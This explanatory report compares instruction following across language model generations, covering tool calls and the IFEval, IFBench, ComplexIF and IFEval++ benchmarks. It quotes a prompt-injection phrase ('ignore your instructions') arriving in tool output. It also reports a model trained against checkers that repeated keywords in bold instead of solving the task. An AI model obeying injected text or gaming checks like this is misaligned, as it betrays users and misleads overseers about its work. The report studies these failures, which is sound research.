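# Instruction following across language model generations and its effect on tool use

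## What is instruction following, and how does a model use a tool?

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. It writes by picking a piece, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train their models further on conversations so that the models reply to requests. Requests usually include requirements, such as a word limit or a language to answer in. Instruction following means producing output that meets those requirements.

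On its own, a model can only write. Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OPAQUETOOLSBENCH*, describe its limits: its knowledge is frozen, it cannot act in the world, and it is often unreliable at simple tasks such as adding numbers. Developers work around these limits by connecting the model to tools, which are ordinary programs such as a search engine, a calculator or a database. The model then has to decide when to use them. Following instructions is another skill, and people often expect a model that does it precisely to also know when to search and when not to. Testing that expectation requires a closer look at what each skill involves.

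### The prompt and the rules in it

A model's prompt is the text it receives before it writes. OpenAI (2025) describes the structure of a prompt in its Model Spec, a public document on how the company wants its models to behave. A prompt is a list of messages, each with a role that records where it came from. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the person typing. The list also includes the model's earlier replies and the output of tools. When messages conflict, a system message outranks a developer message, which outranks a user message, and between two messages of the same rank the later one takes precedence. Tool output has no authority by default. If a tool returns a web page containing the sentence "ignore your instructions", the model should treat the sentence as part of the page and continue its task.

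People usually call the developer's standing instructions the "system prompt", even where OpenAI would classify them as a developer message. *The End of Shouting*, a 2025 article on writing prompts for OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, reproduces the full system prompt of Cerebro, a bookmarking tool. Cerebro turns a saved web page into a summary card with a cleaned-up title, a one-sentence teaser, a content type, some tags and a longer summary. The longer summary follows one of seven layouts, depending on the content type. The model has one tool, a web search.

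Cut down to a size that is easy to keep in mind, the summariser's system prompt might read:

> Summarise the bookmarked page. Give three to seven tags, all in lowercase. Reply with a JSON object and nothing else. Search the web if the item is a restaurant.

A constraint is one requirement on the output, such as the number of tags, the lowercase letters or the bare JSON object. (JSON is a plain-text format for labelled fields that other software can read.) These three constraints are verifiable, because a short program can count the tags, look for capitals and try to parse the JSON without human judgement. A short program can't check many of Cerebro's other requirements, including that the title be "extremely scannable".

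The restaurant sentence, by contrast, has a condition (the item is a restaurant) and a required response (search the web). Such an instruction is a formal rule if both parts are exact enough for a fixed procedure to check. The condition here may not be, because a magazine's review of a restaurant could count as a restaurant or as an article, and Cerebro's full prompt mentions articles under both headings. But the output contains a field for the content type, so a checker can require that the log contain a search whenever this field reads "restaurant". This tests whether the model acted on its own classification, not whether the classification was correct. Turning checks like this into a benchmark score requires further choices.

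### Reasoning models and generations

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI hides this text from users and developers, though it sometimes provides a summary. The category isn't strict, because one model can run with or without reasoning. GPT-5.1's reasoning effort, for example, can be set to none, low, medium or high, and the default is none. A comparison of two models at different settings therefore measures the effect of the settings as well as the models.

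A generation is a model release that succeeds an earlier one from the same developer, as GPT-5.2 succeeded GPT-5.1. By late 2026 OpenAI's line had reached GPT-6.2. Variants that a developer releases side by side are not separate generations. GPT-5.6, for example, comes as Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI recommends Sol for the hardest work, Terra for a balance of intelligence and cost, and Luna for cheap work in bulk. A difference in performance between Sol and Luna shows what a customer gets for paying more and is not evidence of progress over time.

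Developers tend to announce improvements in instruction following and tool use together. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* lists both "instruction following" and "tool calling and context management" among the improvements over GPT-5.1. The second phrase could cover better-formed calls, better decisions about when to make them, or both. Looking at how a call works shows the difference between the two.

### One tool call, step by step

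Suppose the bookmark is the website of Bardele, an Italian restaurant in Berlin and the worked example in *The End of Shouting*. Before anything else happens, the developer has to describe the search tool to the model. A minimal description looks like this:

```json
{
  "name": "web_search",
  "description": "Searches the web and returns short extracts with their sources.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
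    "properties": { "query": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["query"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

This is the tool's schema, the formal description of its name, its arguments and their permitted types. The search requires one text argument, `query`, and the last line forbids any others.

The description then goes into the prompt, so the model receives the tool as text. Anthropic's *Define tools* gives the template for its Claude models: a sentence announcing that tools are available, formatting instructions, the tool definitions, and then the developer's system prompt. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes a similar arrangement, with the definitions inserted into the system message in a syntax that OpenAI's models were trained on.

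Hallinan and colleagues put this in symbols. A tool $t_i$ has four parts, a name $n_i$, documentation $d_i$, parameters $p_i$ and the executable function $e_i$. Given a request $q$, the model $M$ samples its output $s$ from

$$s \sim P_M(s \mid q, (n_1, d_1, p_1), \ldots, (n_n, d_n, p_n)).$$

The function $e_i$ does not appear on the right-hand side. The model has only the tool's description to work from, so if the description is poor, the model can learn what the tool does only by trying it.

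Next the model writes. For Bardele, a good output at this point is a tool call, which is text in a set format that names a tool and supplies its arguments:

```json
{ "name": "web_search", "input": { "query": "Bardele Berlin restaurant review" } }
```

The search has not run yet. *Better Models*, a programmer's post from July 2026 about a bug in a coding agent, explains that the model has learned a convention for writing tool calls, and other software picks them out of the text. That software, called the harness, supplies the tools, checks each call against the schema, runs the ones that pass and returns the results. Here it would confirm that a tool named `web_search` exists and that `query` contains text, then run the search.

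The harness adds the result to the conversation as a new message and runs the model again on the longer text. In the notation above, the call is $c = \langle n_i, \mathrm{args}_i \rangle$, the result is $r_i = e_i(\mathrm{args}_i)$, and the model samples from $P_M(s' \mid q, \mathcal{T}, c, r_i)$, where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of all tools. The model may write another call, which repeats the loop, or the final answer. Cerebro's published card for Bardele has a paragraph on critical opinion that draws on and links to the Michelin Guide and the site Berlin Food Stories.

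Anthropic's *How tool use works* distinguishes tools that run in the developer's application from tools that Anthropic runs on its own servers, such as web search. In both cases, the model only writes the request.

### Whether, which, and with what arguments

A model with access to tools makes three choices: whether to call a tool (the tool decision), which tool to call, and what arguments to give it. These choices are separate, so developers can take some away from the model and leave it the others. In Anthropic's interface, the default setting, `auto`, leaves all three to the model. Under `any`, the model must call a tool but chooses which one and its arguments. Under `tool`, the developer names the tool and the model chooses only the arguments. Under `none`, the model can't call any tools.

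Several of the newest Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, return an error for `any` or `tool`. With those models, a developer who wants a search for every restaurant can either put the requirement in the prompt and rely on the model to follow it, or have the application run the search.

A model can be right about whether to call a tool and which one to call, but still get the arguments wrong. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* gives the example of a weather tool that needs a location and a user who asks only "What's the weather?" The larger Opus models are much more likely to notice that the location is missing and ask for it. A Sonnet model might ask, or might guess New York. The summariser has only a search tool, so it chooses only whether to search and what to search for.

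### Decisions that a rule settles and decisions that the model must judge

Bardele is a restaurant, so the prompt's rule requires the model to search, even if it could recite the critics' opinions from memory. The model has to classify the page correctly and still apply the rule after reading a long web page, but it doesn't need to know anything about itself.

If the bookmark is a manufacturer's page for a coffee grinder, the short prompt has no rule about it, so the model must judge for itself whether it can write the summary without a tool. By default, according to Anthropic, Claude calls a tool when the request matches what the tool offers and the answer isn't already in the conversation, and it replies directly for stable knowledge, creative tasks and conversational turns. Anthropic lists summarisation among the jobs that don't need a tool, and current prices among the things that do.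 A user may want both, because the manufacturer's page leaves out the grinder's current street price.

Many real instructions fall between these two. Cerebro's full prompt requires a search for critics' opinions of a restaurant, but for books, films and television series it permits searching for "missing or current information", and the model has to judge what is missing. A developer can also change how much is left to the model's judgment by adding a sentence. In Anthropic's examples, "Always call a tool first before responding" makes tool use almost entirely a matter of obedience, while "Use your judgment about whether to call a tool or respond directly" leaves the decision to the model.

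The difference matters for comparing generations. When a rule settles the decision, the prompt and the page determine the same right answer for every model, but when the model must judge, the right answer depends partly on what it learned in training. A model trained on reviews of the grinder may not need to search for them, while its predecessor, trained before the grinder came out, may need to. Anyone grading self-judged decisions across generations has to allow for the right answer differing between models.

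### Five ways it can go

The model was right to search for Bardele, but sometimes the correct choice is not to call a tool. For example, if the model is given a page with a complete pancake recipe to summarize, it should write the summary without searching. This correct behavior is easy to overlook in testing because no tool call appears in the log.

Suppose instead that the model reads the pancake recipe and searches for "pancake recipe". The call is well formed and the summary may be fine, but the search is unnecessary. It makes the user wait longer, and the developer may have to pay for it. A tendency to call tools when none is needed is called overuse.

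The opposite failure is a missed call, and a tendency to miss calls is called underuse. Given the Bardele page, the model might skip the search and write, from memory or invention, that critics admire the pasta. The output can still be valid JSON with five lowercase tags, so it can meet every verifiable constraint on it. A rule required the search in this case, so a checker can catch the omission by looking for a search in the log. If the model gives a street price for the grinder without searching, the log is not enough, and someone has to check whether the price was right and whether the model had any good grounds for it.

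Finally, the call itself can be malformed:

```json
{ "name": "web_search", "input": { "query": "Bardele Berlin restaurant review", "cuisine": "Italian" } }
```

The decision to search and the query were both correct, but the schema has no `cuisine` argument, so a strict harness rejects the call. *Better Models* describes the same kind of bug, in which the model got the content of its file edits right but added invented fields such as `requireUnique`. A harness normally sends the error back as a result so that the model can try again. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, Claude usually retries an invalid call two or three times before apologising to the user. Some providers can also block invalid fields while the model is writing, a technique called constrained decoding. Neither remedy helps with unneeded or missed calls, because both address only calls that violate the schema.

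There are decent reasons to expect a model that handles the restaurant rule reliably to do better with the grinder too. Both cases reward careful reading, and if a model obeys rules, its developer can repair bad judgement by writing more of them. OpenAI recommends using the system prompt to describe when, and when not, to use each function. But nobody can write a rule for every page that somebody might bookmark, or a rule that specifies what a model happens to know. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which introduced a revised Model Spec in October 2026, says models need judgement as well as the ability to interpret instructions, for situations that the instructions don't explicitly address. When a new generation satisfies more of its constraints and obeys more of its formal rules, does it also decide better whether to call a tool in cases where no rule applies?

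## How is instruction following measured?

Comparing model generations requires checking thousands of times whether a response met a constraint. Test designers use one of two graders for this. The first is a short program, which can check only verifiable constraints but returns the same verdict every time. The second is another language model, called the judge, which receives the response and a rubric (a list of yes-or-no criteria) and decides whether the response meets each one. A judge can also assess requirements such as Cerebro's "extremely scannable" title, but judges make mistakes, and two judges can disagree about the same title.

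### IFEval and its checkers

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the standard program-checked benchmark. It uses only constraints that a program can check, to avoid human graders, who are slow and expensive, and model graders, whose verdicts depend on their own limits. Each of its 541 prompts contains one to three constraints, drawn from 25 types that include a minimum number of words, a forbidden keyword, an exact number of bullet points, a set closing phrase and a response entirely in lowercase.

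To write the prompts, they attached randomly chosen constraints to simple requests and used a language model to filter out illogical combinations, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words. They then had a model reword each prompt so that models wouldn't score well just because they were familiar with one phrasing. Finally, they edited the results by hand.

One of the prompts asks for a summary of the Wikipedia page on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli. The summary must have at least 300 words, no commas and at least three highlighted section titles. Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, a public implementation of the test, lists the three checkers that come with it:

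| Checker | What the program does |
|---|---|
| `punctuation:no_comma` | fails the response if it contains a comma |
| `detectable_format:number_highlighted_sections` | counts the passages marked with asterisks and requires three |
| `length_constraints:number_words` | counts the words and requires 300 |

Suppose a model opens with "Sure, here is your summary:" and follows it with 297 words that contain three highlighted titles and no commas. The opening line brings the response to 302 words, so it passes the length check. It also passes the highlighting check, but it fails the first check because of the comma after "Sure".

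Instruction-level accuracy is the share of all constraints that the model satisfied, so this response adds two satisfied constraints out of three. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model satisfied every constraint, so this response counts as a failure. When Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023, it met 83.57% of the constraints but satisfied every constraint on only 76.89% of the prompts.

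Those figures use strict checking, which tests the response exactly as the model wrote it and can reject responses that most people would accept. For example, if a prompt requires an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the added asterisks break the match. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a loose check, which also tests the response with its asterisks, first line, and last line removed, separately and in every combination. A constraint counts as satisfied if any of the eight versions, including the original, passes.

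Loose checking, by contrast, can pass responses that broke a rule. In the summary of Raymond III, the comma check passes once the program drops the first line, and the length check passes on the full text. The response therefore gets full marks, although no single version of it has both 300 words and no commas. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this problem and treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

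IFEval produces four scores because it has two ways of counting and two ways of checking. Inspect Evals reports the average of all four as its final accuracy. GPT-4's four scores in 2023 ranged from 76.89% to 85.37%. If two model generations differ by that much, it may be only because their developers reported different types of score.

None of the four assesses the quality of the response. Another IFEval prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requires an answer of fewer than 487 words. The sample response gives John Gamgee, London and 1876, but the checker only counts words, so an answer under the limit with the wrong name, place and year would also pass.

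### IFBench and the 25 familiar constraints

By 2025, models with as few as two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model; large models have hundreds of billions) were scoring above 80% on IFEval. They may have learned to follow constraints in general, or only the 25 types IFEval tests. Developers were training for the test. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) cites the technical report on Nemotron-4 340B, which describes training data made by combining requests with IFEval's own constraint types.

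Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to separate the two explanations. It has 58 new constraint types, some suggested by people who use language models and others written to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. One requires the response to contain two statements for every question, another requires every Nth word to be in French, and a third requires every standard punctuation mark, including the interrobang (?!). The requests come from unreleased conversations in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, so that no model could have trained on them. Human annotators checked that each constraint made sense with its request. The benchmark has 300 prompts and keeps IFEval's strict and loose checks. In a second version, the model first receives an ordinary response and then a request to rewrite it to meet a constraint.

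Leading models that did well on IFEval, including Claude 4 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval, learning its particular constraints rather than the general skill. The gap alone doesn't prove this, because the team deliberately chose difficult constraints for IFBench. Even a model with no special training on IFEval might follow a word limit more reliably than a fixed ratio of statements to questions.

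Their training experiments are better evidence. They trained a small model on 29 constraint types of their own plus between five and 25 of IFEval's types. Adding more of IFEval's types raised the IFEval score but made much less difference on IFBench. In another experiment, they kept the constraint types the same and changed only the numbers between training and testing. For example, a model might be trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and then tested on limits of 1 to 20. It consistently scored lower than a model trained on the same range as the test, so the ability to follow even "at most N sentences" depended partly on the values of N used in training. The experiments show that this effect is real, but they used small models and can't establish how much of a commercial model's IFEval score comes from it.

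### Good compliance, bad answers

Pyatkin and colleagues also showed that a model trained directly against the checkers can neglect the task itself. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The checking programs determined the reward. One prompt in their study contains a problem about the best price for a flower shop's pots and requires a response of at least 972 words that includes several keywords, such as "shoulder" and "interview". The trained model wrote the keywords in bold over and over instead of solving the problem.

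That was an extreme case, but the average response got worse too. The team had GPT-4.1 rate how well responses answered each request with the constraint removed, and responses from before the training scored higher. Training raised the model's IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2 but lowered its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general response quality, from 33.5 to 21.3. Adding a second reward for general quality brought AlpacaEval 2 back to 31.6 and left IFEval at 86.1. IFEval scores can therefore rise between generations while answers get worse, so readers also need a separate measure of quality.

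Another complaint is that the constraints are arbitrary. Pyatkin and colleagues accept that some of theirs seem contrived. Ai2 (2026), the institute behind IFBench, replies that people often ask for several things at once and that missing one can ruin the answer. This is a fair defence of combining constraints, but it doesn't justify odd ones, such as writing every fifth word in French. If following odd constraints takes the same skill as following ordinary ones, which still needs testing, the oddness is harmless and even helps, because developers are less likely to have trained on odd constraints.

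The summariser's prompt also differs from IFEval in scope, since it requires lowercase only in the tags, whereas IFEval's lowercase constraint covers the whole response. *LIFT* (2026), which introduces a benchmark with constraints on parts of a response, classes the constraints in IFEval and IFBench as global. A model could do well on IFEval and IFBench and still put the summariser's entire card in lowercase.

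### ComplexConstraints: rules that depend on each other

Surge AI, a company that supplies expert-written data to AI developers, built ComplexConstraints, a benchmark with only 75 prompts but 10 to 40 criteria for each, 1,559 in total. People who do the kind of work involved wrote them. In one prompt, the owner of an Indian restaurant needs a weekly staff schedule that covers language requirements, religious restrictions on preparing pork, a dishwasher every night, individual days off and extra staff on shifts with a trainee.

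Many of these constraints can't be checked one at a time. The need for extra staff depends on where the schedule puts the trainees, and moving a trainee can take away someone else's day off. Surge AI distinguishes several kinds of constraint. Conditional constraints apply only in certain circumstances, such as a rule that customers below some balance get an automatic refund unless their fraud score is too high. Planning constraints require an arrangement that satisfies everything at once. In multistep constraints, each result feeds the next, so a wrong exchange rate makes every later figure in an expense report wrong. Some constraints forbid something, and others are implicit. For example, staff whose religion forbids preparing pork shouldn't be assigned to it, even if the manager never says so.

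The idea has a precedent in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (2024), which introduced a benchmark with yes-or-no questions about each constraint and how the constraints combine. Conditional constraints have the same structure as the summariser's restaurant rule. But ComplexConstraints involves no tools, so a good score is evidence that a model can apply conditions in text and only indirect evidence that it will search when a rule requires it.

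Because a judge grades the responses, the wording of each criterion matters. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Surge AI's writers calibrate that wording. The writer grades a sample response by hand and checks that the judge agrees, then edits the response so that the correct verdict flips and checks that the judge's verdict flips too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge flagged "his heart" as a violation. The writer fixed this by specifying that alliteration meant the repetition of stressed consonant sounds at the start of words.

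The writers also have to decide what the user wants. Mehta and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish. A literal rubric would reward a list of beginner's vocabulary. Program-checked tests avoid such decisions, but Mehta and colleagues argue that this makes them less valid, since nonsense can pass IFEval. The drawback of Surge AI's approach is that the score depends on how the experts read each request. A second expert reviews each prompt, and a senior reviewer settles disagreements.

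### ComplexIF: long conversations and both graders

*COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of grading and adds multi-turn conversations. Users often state a requirement early and expect it to hold ten messages later, and a single-prompt test can't measure whether the model still follows it.

One of ComplexIF's two parts, the verifiable split, has 1,245 tasks, each with one to three constraints and four to ten user messages. To build a task, Xu and colleagues take a request from an existing dataset and remove its formatting requirements. A language model playing the user plans a conversation about the topic. The pipeline then draws constraints from IFBench, and a model works the first into the user's opening message and any others into later ones. A program discards the task if the rewording changed a number or a quoted phrase. Next, a strong model plays the assistant,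 and the simulated user adapts its planned messages to the replies. Finally, the strong model writes up to eight versions of the last response, and the task stays in the benchmark only if at least one version satisfies every constraint.

This last filter removes impossible tasks, but it also makes the test depend on the two models that served as the assistant, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Tasks that passed the filter with Opus 4.6 were easier for almost every model, by up to 12 points. The filter would also have excluded any task that only a later generation could solve.

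The rubric split has 1,471 tasks, 529 of which include a system prompt, and each task has up to 20 criteria. It builds on AdvancedIF, an earlier Meta benchmark with human-written rubrics. Programs check 2,044 of the 10,003 criteria, and a judge checks the rest. In both splits, the model under test receives the whole conversation and writes only the final response.

Two of the failures that Xu and colleagues present show why they wanted both graders. In the first, the user asked for a poem in which the last word of each sentence becomes the first word of the next. Opus 4.6 ended one sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light", and the program rejected it. A human reader or a lenient judge might well have accepted this. In the second, the system prompt described a social media adviser called Pixel, who knows about trends only up to early 2023 and must say so when asked about later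 ones. The user asked what was popular in June 2024, and Gemini 3.1 Pro confidently gave the "latest" advice. A program could confirm that the response had the required emoji and hashtag, but only a reader who understood the text could tell that the admission was missing.

### How far to trust a judge

Xu and colleagues had three judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B) grade the same responses from 14 models. Pairs of judges agreed on 94% to 96% of the criteria. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because about 90% of judged criteria pass under any judge, and two judges who passed criteria at random at that rate would agree about 85% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was between 0.53 and 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

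The judges ranked the models in almost the same order, but Opus 4.6 passed 68.1% of the responses on average and GPT-5.5 only 61.2%. That gap of about seven points is much larger than the 1.8 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, on the same split. A developer who changed judges between releases could mistake the change for a generation of progress, or fail to see a real improvement of that size. Rubric scores are worth comparing only when the same judge produced them, ideally by grading all the responses together.

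### Accuracy and compounding

Let $v_{ij}$ be 1 if the response to prompt $i$ satisfies its constraint $j$, and 0 otherwise. If prompt $i$ has $m_i$ constraints, the response passes when

$$s_i = \prod_{j=1}^{m_i} v_{ij} = 1,$$

because a single zero makes the whole product zero. Over $N$ prompts, the two kinds of accuracy are

$$\text{prompt-level} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i, \qquad \text{instruction-level} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j v_{ij}}{\sum_i m_i}.$$

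The two can be far apart when prompts have many constraints. Suppose a model satisfies each of ten constraints 95% of the time, and its failures are independent, so that missing one constraint doesn't change the chance of missing another. It satisfies all ten with probability

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

With 20 constraints, about the average for ComplexConstraints, the chance of satisfying all of them is 36%. Small improvements per constraint also produce large gains in the overall score. If the next generation satisfies each constraint 98% of the time instead of 95%, its chance of satisfying all ten rises from 60% to 82%, a gain of 22 points on the leaderboard.

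Judges' mistakes compound too. If a judge wrongly rejected 1% of satisfied criteria, and its errors were independent, it would fail about 18% of flawless responses to a prompt with 20 criteria.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. The model would satisfy all ten constraints 95% of the time if its failures always fell on the same responses, but only 50% of the time if no two failures ever fell on the same response. Real failures could move the figure in either direction. A wrong exchange rate breaks several criteria at once, which raises the figure, while a tight word limit conflicts with a demand for detail, which lowers it.

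Xu and colleagues checked this on ComplexIF's verifiable split. They raised each model's success rate on single constraints to the power of two or three to predict its success on tasks with two or three constraints. Every model did better than predicted, by about three points on average with two constraints and six with three. They attribute this to some tasks making all of their constraints harder to meet, so that failures cluster in those tasks. The product is a decent rough guide, but it can't be expected to be exact for a rubric of 30 interlocking criteria.

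### Repeated runs and reworded prompts

Accuracy usually comes from one response per prompt. Models normally pick each next piece of text partly at random, so a second run might go differently. Pass^k is the chance that a model succeeds on all of $k$ independent runs of the same task. If its chance of success on task $i$ is $p_i$, then over $N$ tasks

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^{\,k}.$$

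Runs can safely be treated as independent here because each starts afresh. If a model always passes one task and passes another half the time, its expected accuracy across the two is 75%. Its pass^3, the chance of passing all three runs of a task, averages $(1^3 + 0.5^3)/2$, or about 56%. Cubing the average accuracy would wrongly give 42%, so pass^k can't be calculated from a published accuracy. Pass^k is also easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance of at least one success in $k$ runs, which rises with more runs while pass^k falls. ComplexIF's filter of eight attempts uses pass@8.

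Even a model that passes the same prompt every time may fail when somebody words it differently. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, introduced reliable@k to measure this. They group each prompt with close variants, which they call cousin prompts. For a group of $k$ prompts with responses $y_1, \ldots, y_k$,

$$\text{reliable@}k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if all of } y_1, \ldots, y_k \text{ pass,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

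and a model's overall score is the average over groups.

One group of prompts starts with a request for a blog post of at least 400 words about getting a good night's sleep. The first cousin prompt rewords the request, the second changes the length to around 450 words, and the third keeps the original limit but adds a harmless instruction about blank lines between paragraphs, which the checker ignores. If a model writes 430, 415, 560 and 440 words for the four prompts, only the 560-word post fails, because it should have been around 450 words. The model's accuracy on the group is 75% and its reliable@4 is 0.

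Dong and colleagues expanded each of the 541 IFEval prompts into a group of ten in this way and named the result IFEval++. By default, each model always picked its most probable next piece of text, which removes randomness from its responses. A repeated run should then give the same response, so pass^10 would equal accuracy, while reliable@10 can still fall well below it.

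## Do newer models follow instructions more reliably?

Newer models mostly do better, but the gains differ a lot between developers and between kinds of instruction. The clearest improvement is on IFEval and its tenfold extension, IFEval++. GPT-3.5-turbo-1106, which OpenAI released in November 2023, satisfied every constraint in 61.6% of IFEval's prompts, while GPT-5, released in August 2025, did so in 95.9%. On IFEval++, Dong and colleagues counted a success only if a model passed all ten related prompts in a group. GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 scored 27.9% by this measure and GPT-5 scored 78.4%.

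### Ten versions of one request

The study tests 46 models, 20 proprietary and 26 open-weight (anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters). Its prompts form 541 groups, each with one IFEval prompt and nine variants. Three variants reword the prompt (rephrasing), three add a harmless instruction (distractors), and three change a constraint (reconfiguration). Some constraints, such as a requirement to use JSON, have no number to change, so reconfiguration keeps the constraint and changes the task instead.

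A language model wrote the cousin prompts, and a faulty one would make every model look unreliable. The team therefore had GPT-5-mini screen them, with the code of IFEval's checkers in its prompt. In two trials with planted errors, GPT-5-mini caught 898 of 900 and 2,997 of 3,000. GPT-5 passed 78.4% of the groups. No model can pass a group that contains an impossible prompt, so at most 21.6% of the groups can contain one.

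| Model | IFEval accuracy (%) | reliable@10 (%) | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 78.4 | 17.5 | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 71.0 | 21.1 | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.3 | 61.6 | 22.7 | 27% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 | 61.6 | 27.9 | 33.7 | 55% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 22.2 | 35.8 | 62% |

Dong and colleagues report drops of 18.3% for GPT-5 and 54.7% for GPT-3.5, which are relative to each model's own starting score, not percentage points. A model passes a group only if it passes the original prompt and all its cousins, so 18.3% is the share of GPT-5's successes on original prompts that came with a failure on at least one cousin. If a developer tries a prompt once on GPT-5 and it works, there is roughly a one in five chance that at least one of nine small variations will fail. With GPT-3.5, the chance was more than 50%.

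Some of this drop is expected, because each group of ten prompts gives a model ten chances to fail. If GPT-5 passed each prompt with probability 0.959 and its failures were independent, it would pass only about 66% of the groups. It passed more than that, so its failures cluster on particular requests. On the same assumption, GPT-3.5 would have passed fewer than 1% of groups. Higher accuracy alone shrinks the drop, so GPT-5's smaller drop is weak evidence that it is more consistent than its accuracy would suggest.

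Dong and colleagues argue that reliability is nonetheless a separate property, citing changes in the rankings. Among the open-weight models, Gemma 3 27B came 17th on accuracy but 7th on reliable@10, just ahead of a model that had beaten it by four points on accuracy. Qwen3-14B likewise overtook the larger Qwen3-32B. These changes in rank exaggerate the differences between models, though, because the models in second to eighth place on reliable@10 all scored between 61.2% and 63.4%, so a difference of a few groups out of 541 can move a model several places.

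Rewording caused the fewest failures. GPT-5 passed all four prompts in 90.4% of groups containing the original and three rephrased cousins, compared with 88.7% for three reconfigured cousins and 86.5% for three distractors. Llama 3.3 scored 88.9% with rephrasing and about 80% with either of the other changes. For the bookmark summariser, this suggests that adding an unrelated sentence to the system prompt is riskier than rewording the sentence about tags.

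A pilot experiment with word limits shows how fragile compliance can be. It took 48 IFEval prompts with a length constraint and filled in every limit from 50 to 800 words in steps of 10, each with "at least", "at most" and "around". The resulting 10,944 prompts were run on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. "Around" caused the most trouble, but changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could also make many responses fail. Added difficulty can't explain those failures, because any response that meets the first limit also meets the second.

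Later models from the same developer tended to be more reliable. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 57.1% on reliable@10, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 71.0%. Both have the same number of parameters, so Dong and colleagues attribute the improvement to training. Llama 3.3 was also the most reliable open-weight model in the study, although it does no reasoning before it answers.

### Attempts to fix it

Dong and colleagues then tried three remedies on small models. One was to predict failures so that a developer could choose a safer wording. They scored each prediction method by how often it ranked a prompt the model would follow above one it wouldn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Asking the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9 scored 0.55 on one model and 0.52 on another. Predicting from how familiar the prompt's wording was to the model worked no better. A simple classifier trained on the model's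 internal activations scored 0.76 on both, which is still too low to depend on.

The team also tried more training as a remedy. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, slightly lowered its reliability. Fine-tuning it on newly generated cousin prompts steadily raised reliable@10, to above 45% after 200 steps. But those cousin prompts came from the same IFEval prompts as the test, and the team removed only exact duplicates, so some of the gain may come from training on prompts similar to those in the test.

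The most effective remedy was to generate several responses and keep one that passes. With three attempts per prompt, Qwen3-4B outperformed Llama 3.3 70B, which has more than 17 times as many parameters but had only one attempt, so this isn't a fair comparison of the models. The benefit levelled off at around 12 attempts. The method is practical for a developer who can check the output. The summariser's developer could use it for the tags and the JSON, but it wouldn't help with the "extremely scannable" title.

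### IFBench scores by family

Dong and colleagues presented their study at ACL, the computational linguistics conference, in July 2026, but the newest model it covers is GPT-5. IFBench results better cover the months after GPT-5's release. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent company that benchmarks AI models, runs IFBench on new releases and counted it towards its Intelligence Index, a composite score of overall ability, until June 2026. *The End of Shouting* reports the company's results for October 2025, and Ai2 reports those for May 2026.

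| Family (developer) | October 2025 (%) | May 2026 (%) | Models in the May figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok (xAI) | 51 | 81–83 | Grok 4.3, Grok 4.20 |
| Gemini (Google) | 52–54 | 77–78 | 3.1 Pro, 3.1 Flash-Lite, 3 Flash |
| GPT (OpenAI) | 61–74 | 74–76 | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 54–57 | 54–59 | Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 |

Grok gained about 30 points in seven months and Gemini about 25. OpenAI's best score rose by only two points, from 74% to 75.9%, and GPT-5.4 at a very high reasoning setting matched the best GPT-5 result from the previous October. OpenAI's lowest score also rose, but the October chart included weaker variants of GPT-5, while both May scores are for models at a very high setting. Claude's score hardly changed. The benchmark has only 300 prompts, so the margin of error on a single run is about five points, and OpenAI's and Claude's small gains could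 both be noise.

Claude Opus 4.7 trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 by around 20 points on IFBench, but it wasn't weaker across the board. In May it scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, level with Gemini 3.1 Pro and three points behind GPT-5.5. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis, whom Ai2 interviewed, attributes the gap to training priorities. He says developers put most of their later training into coding and tool use because gains there carry over to other tasks, but precise instruction following rarely improves as a by-product. If he is right, an IFBench score depends a good deal on whether the developer chose to work on this kind of instruction.

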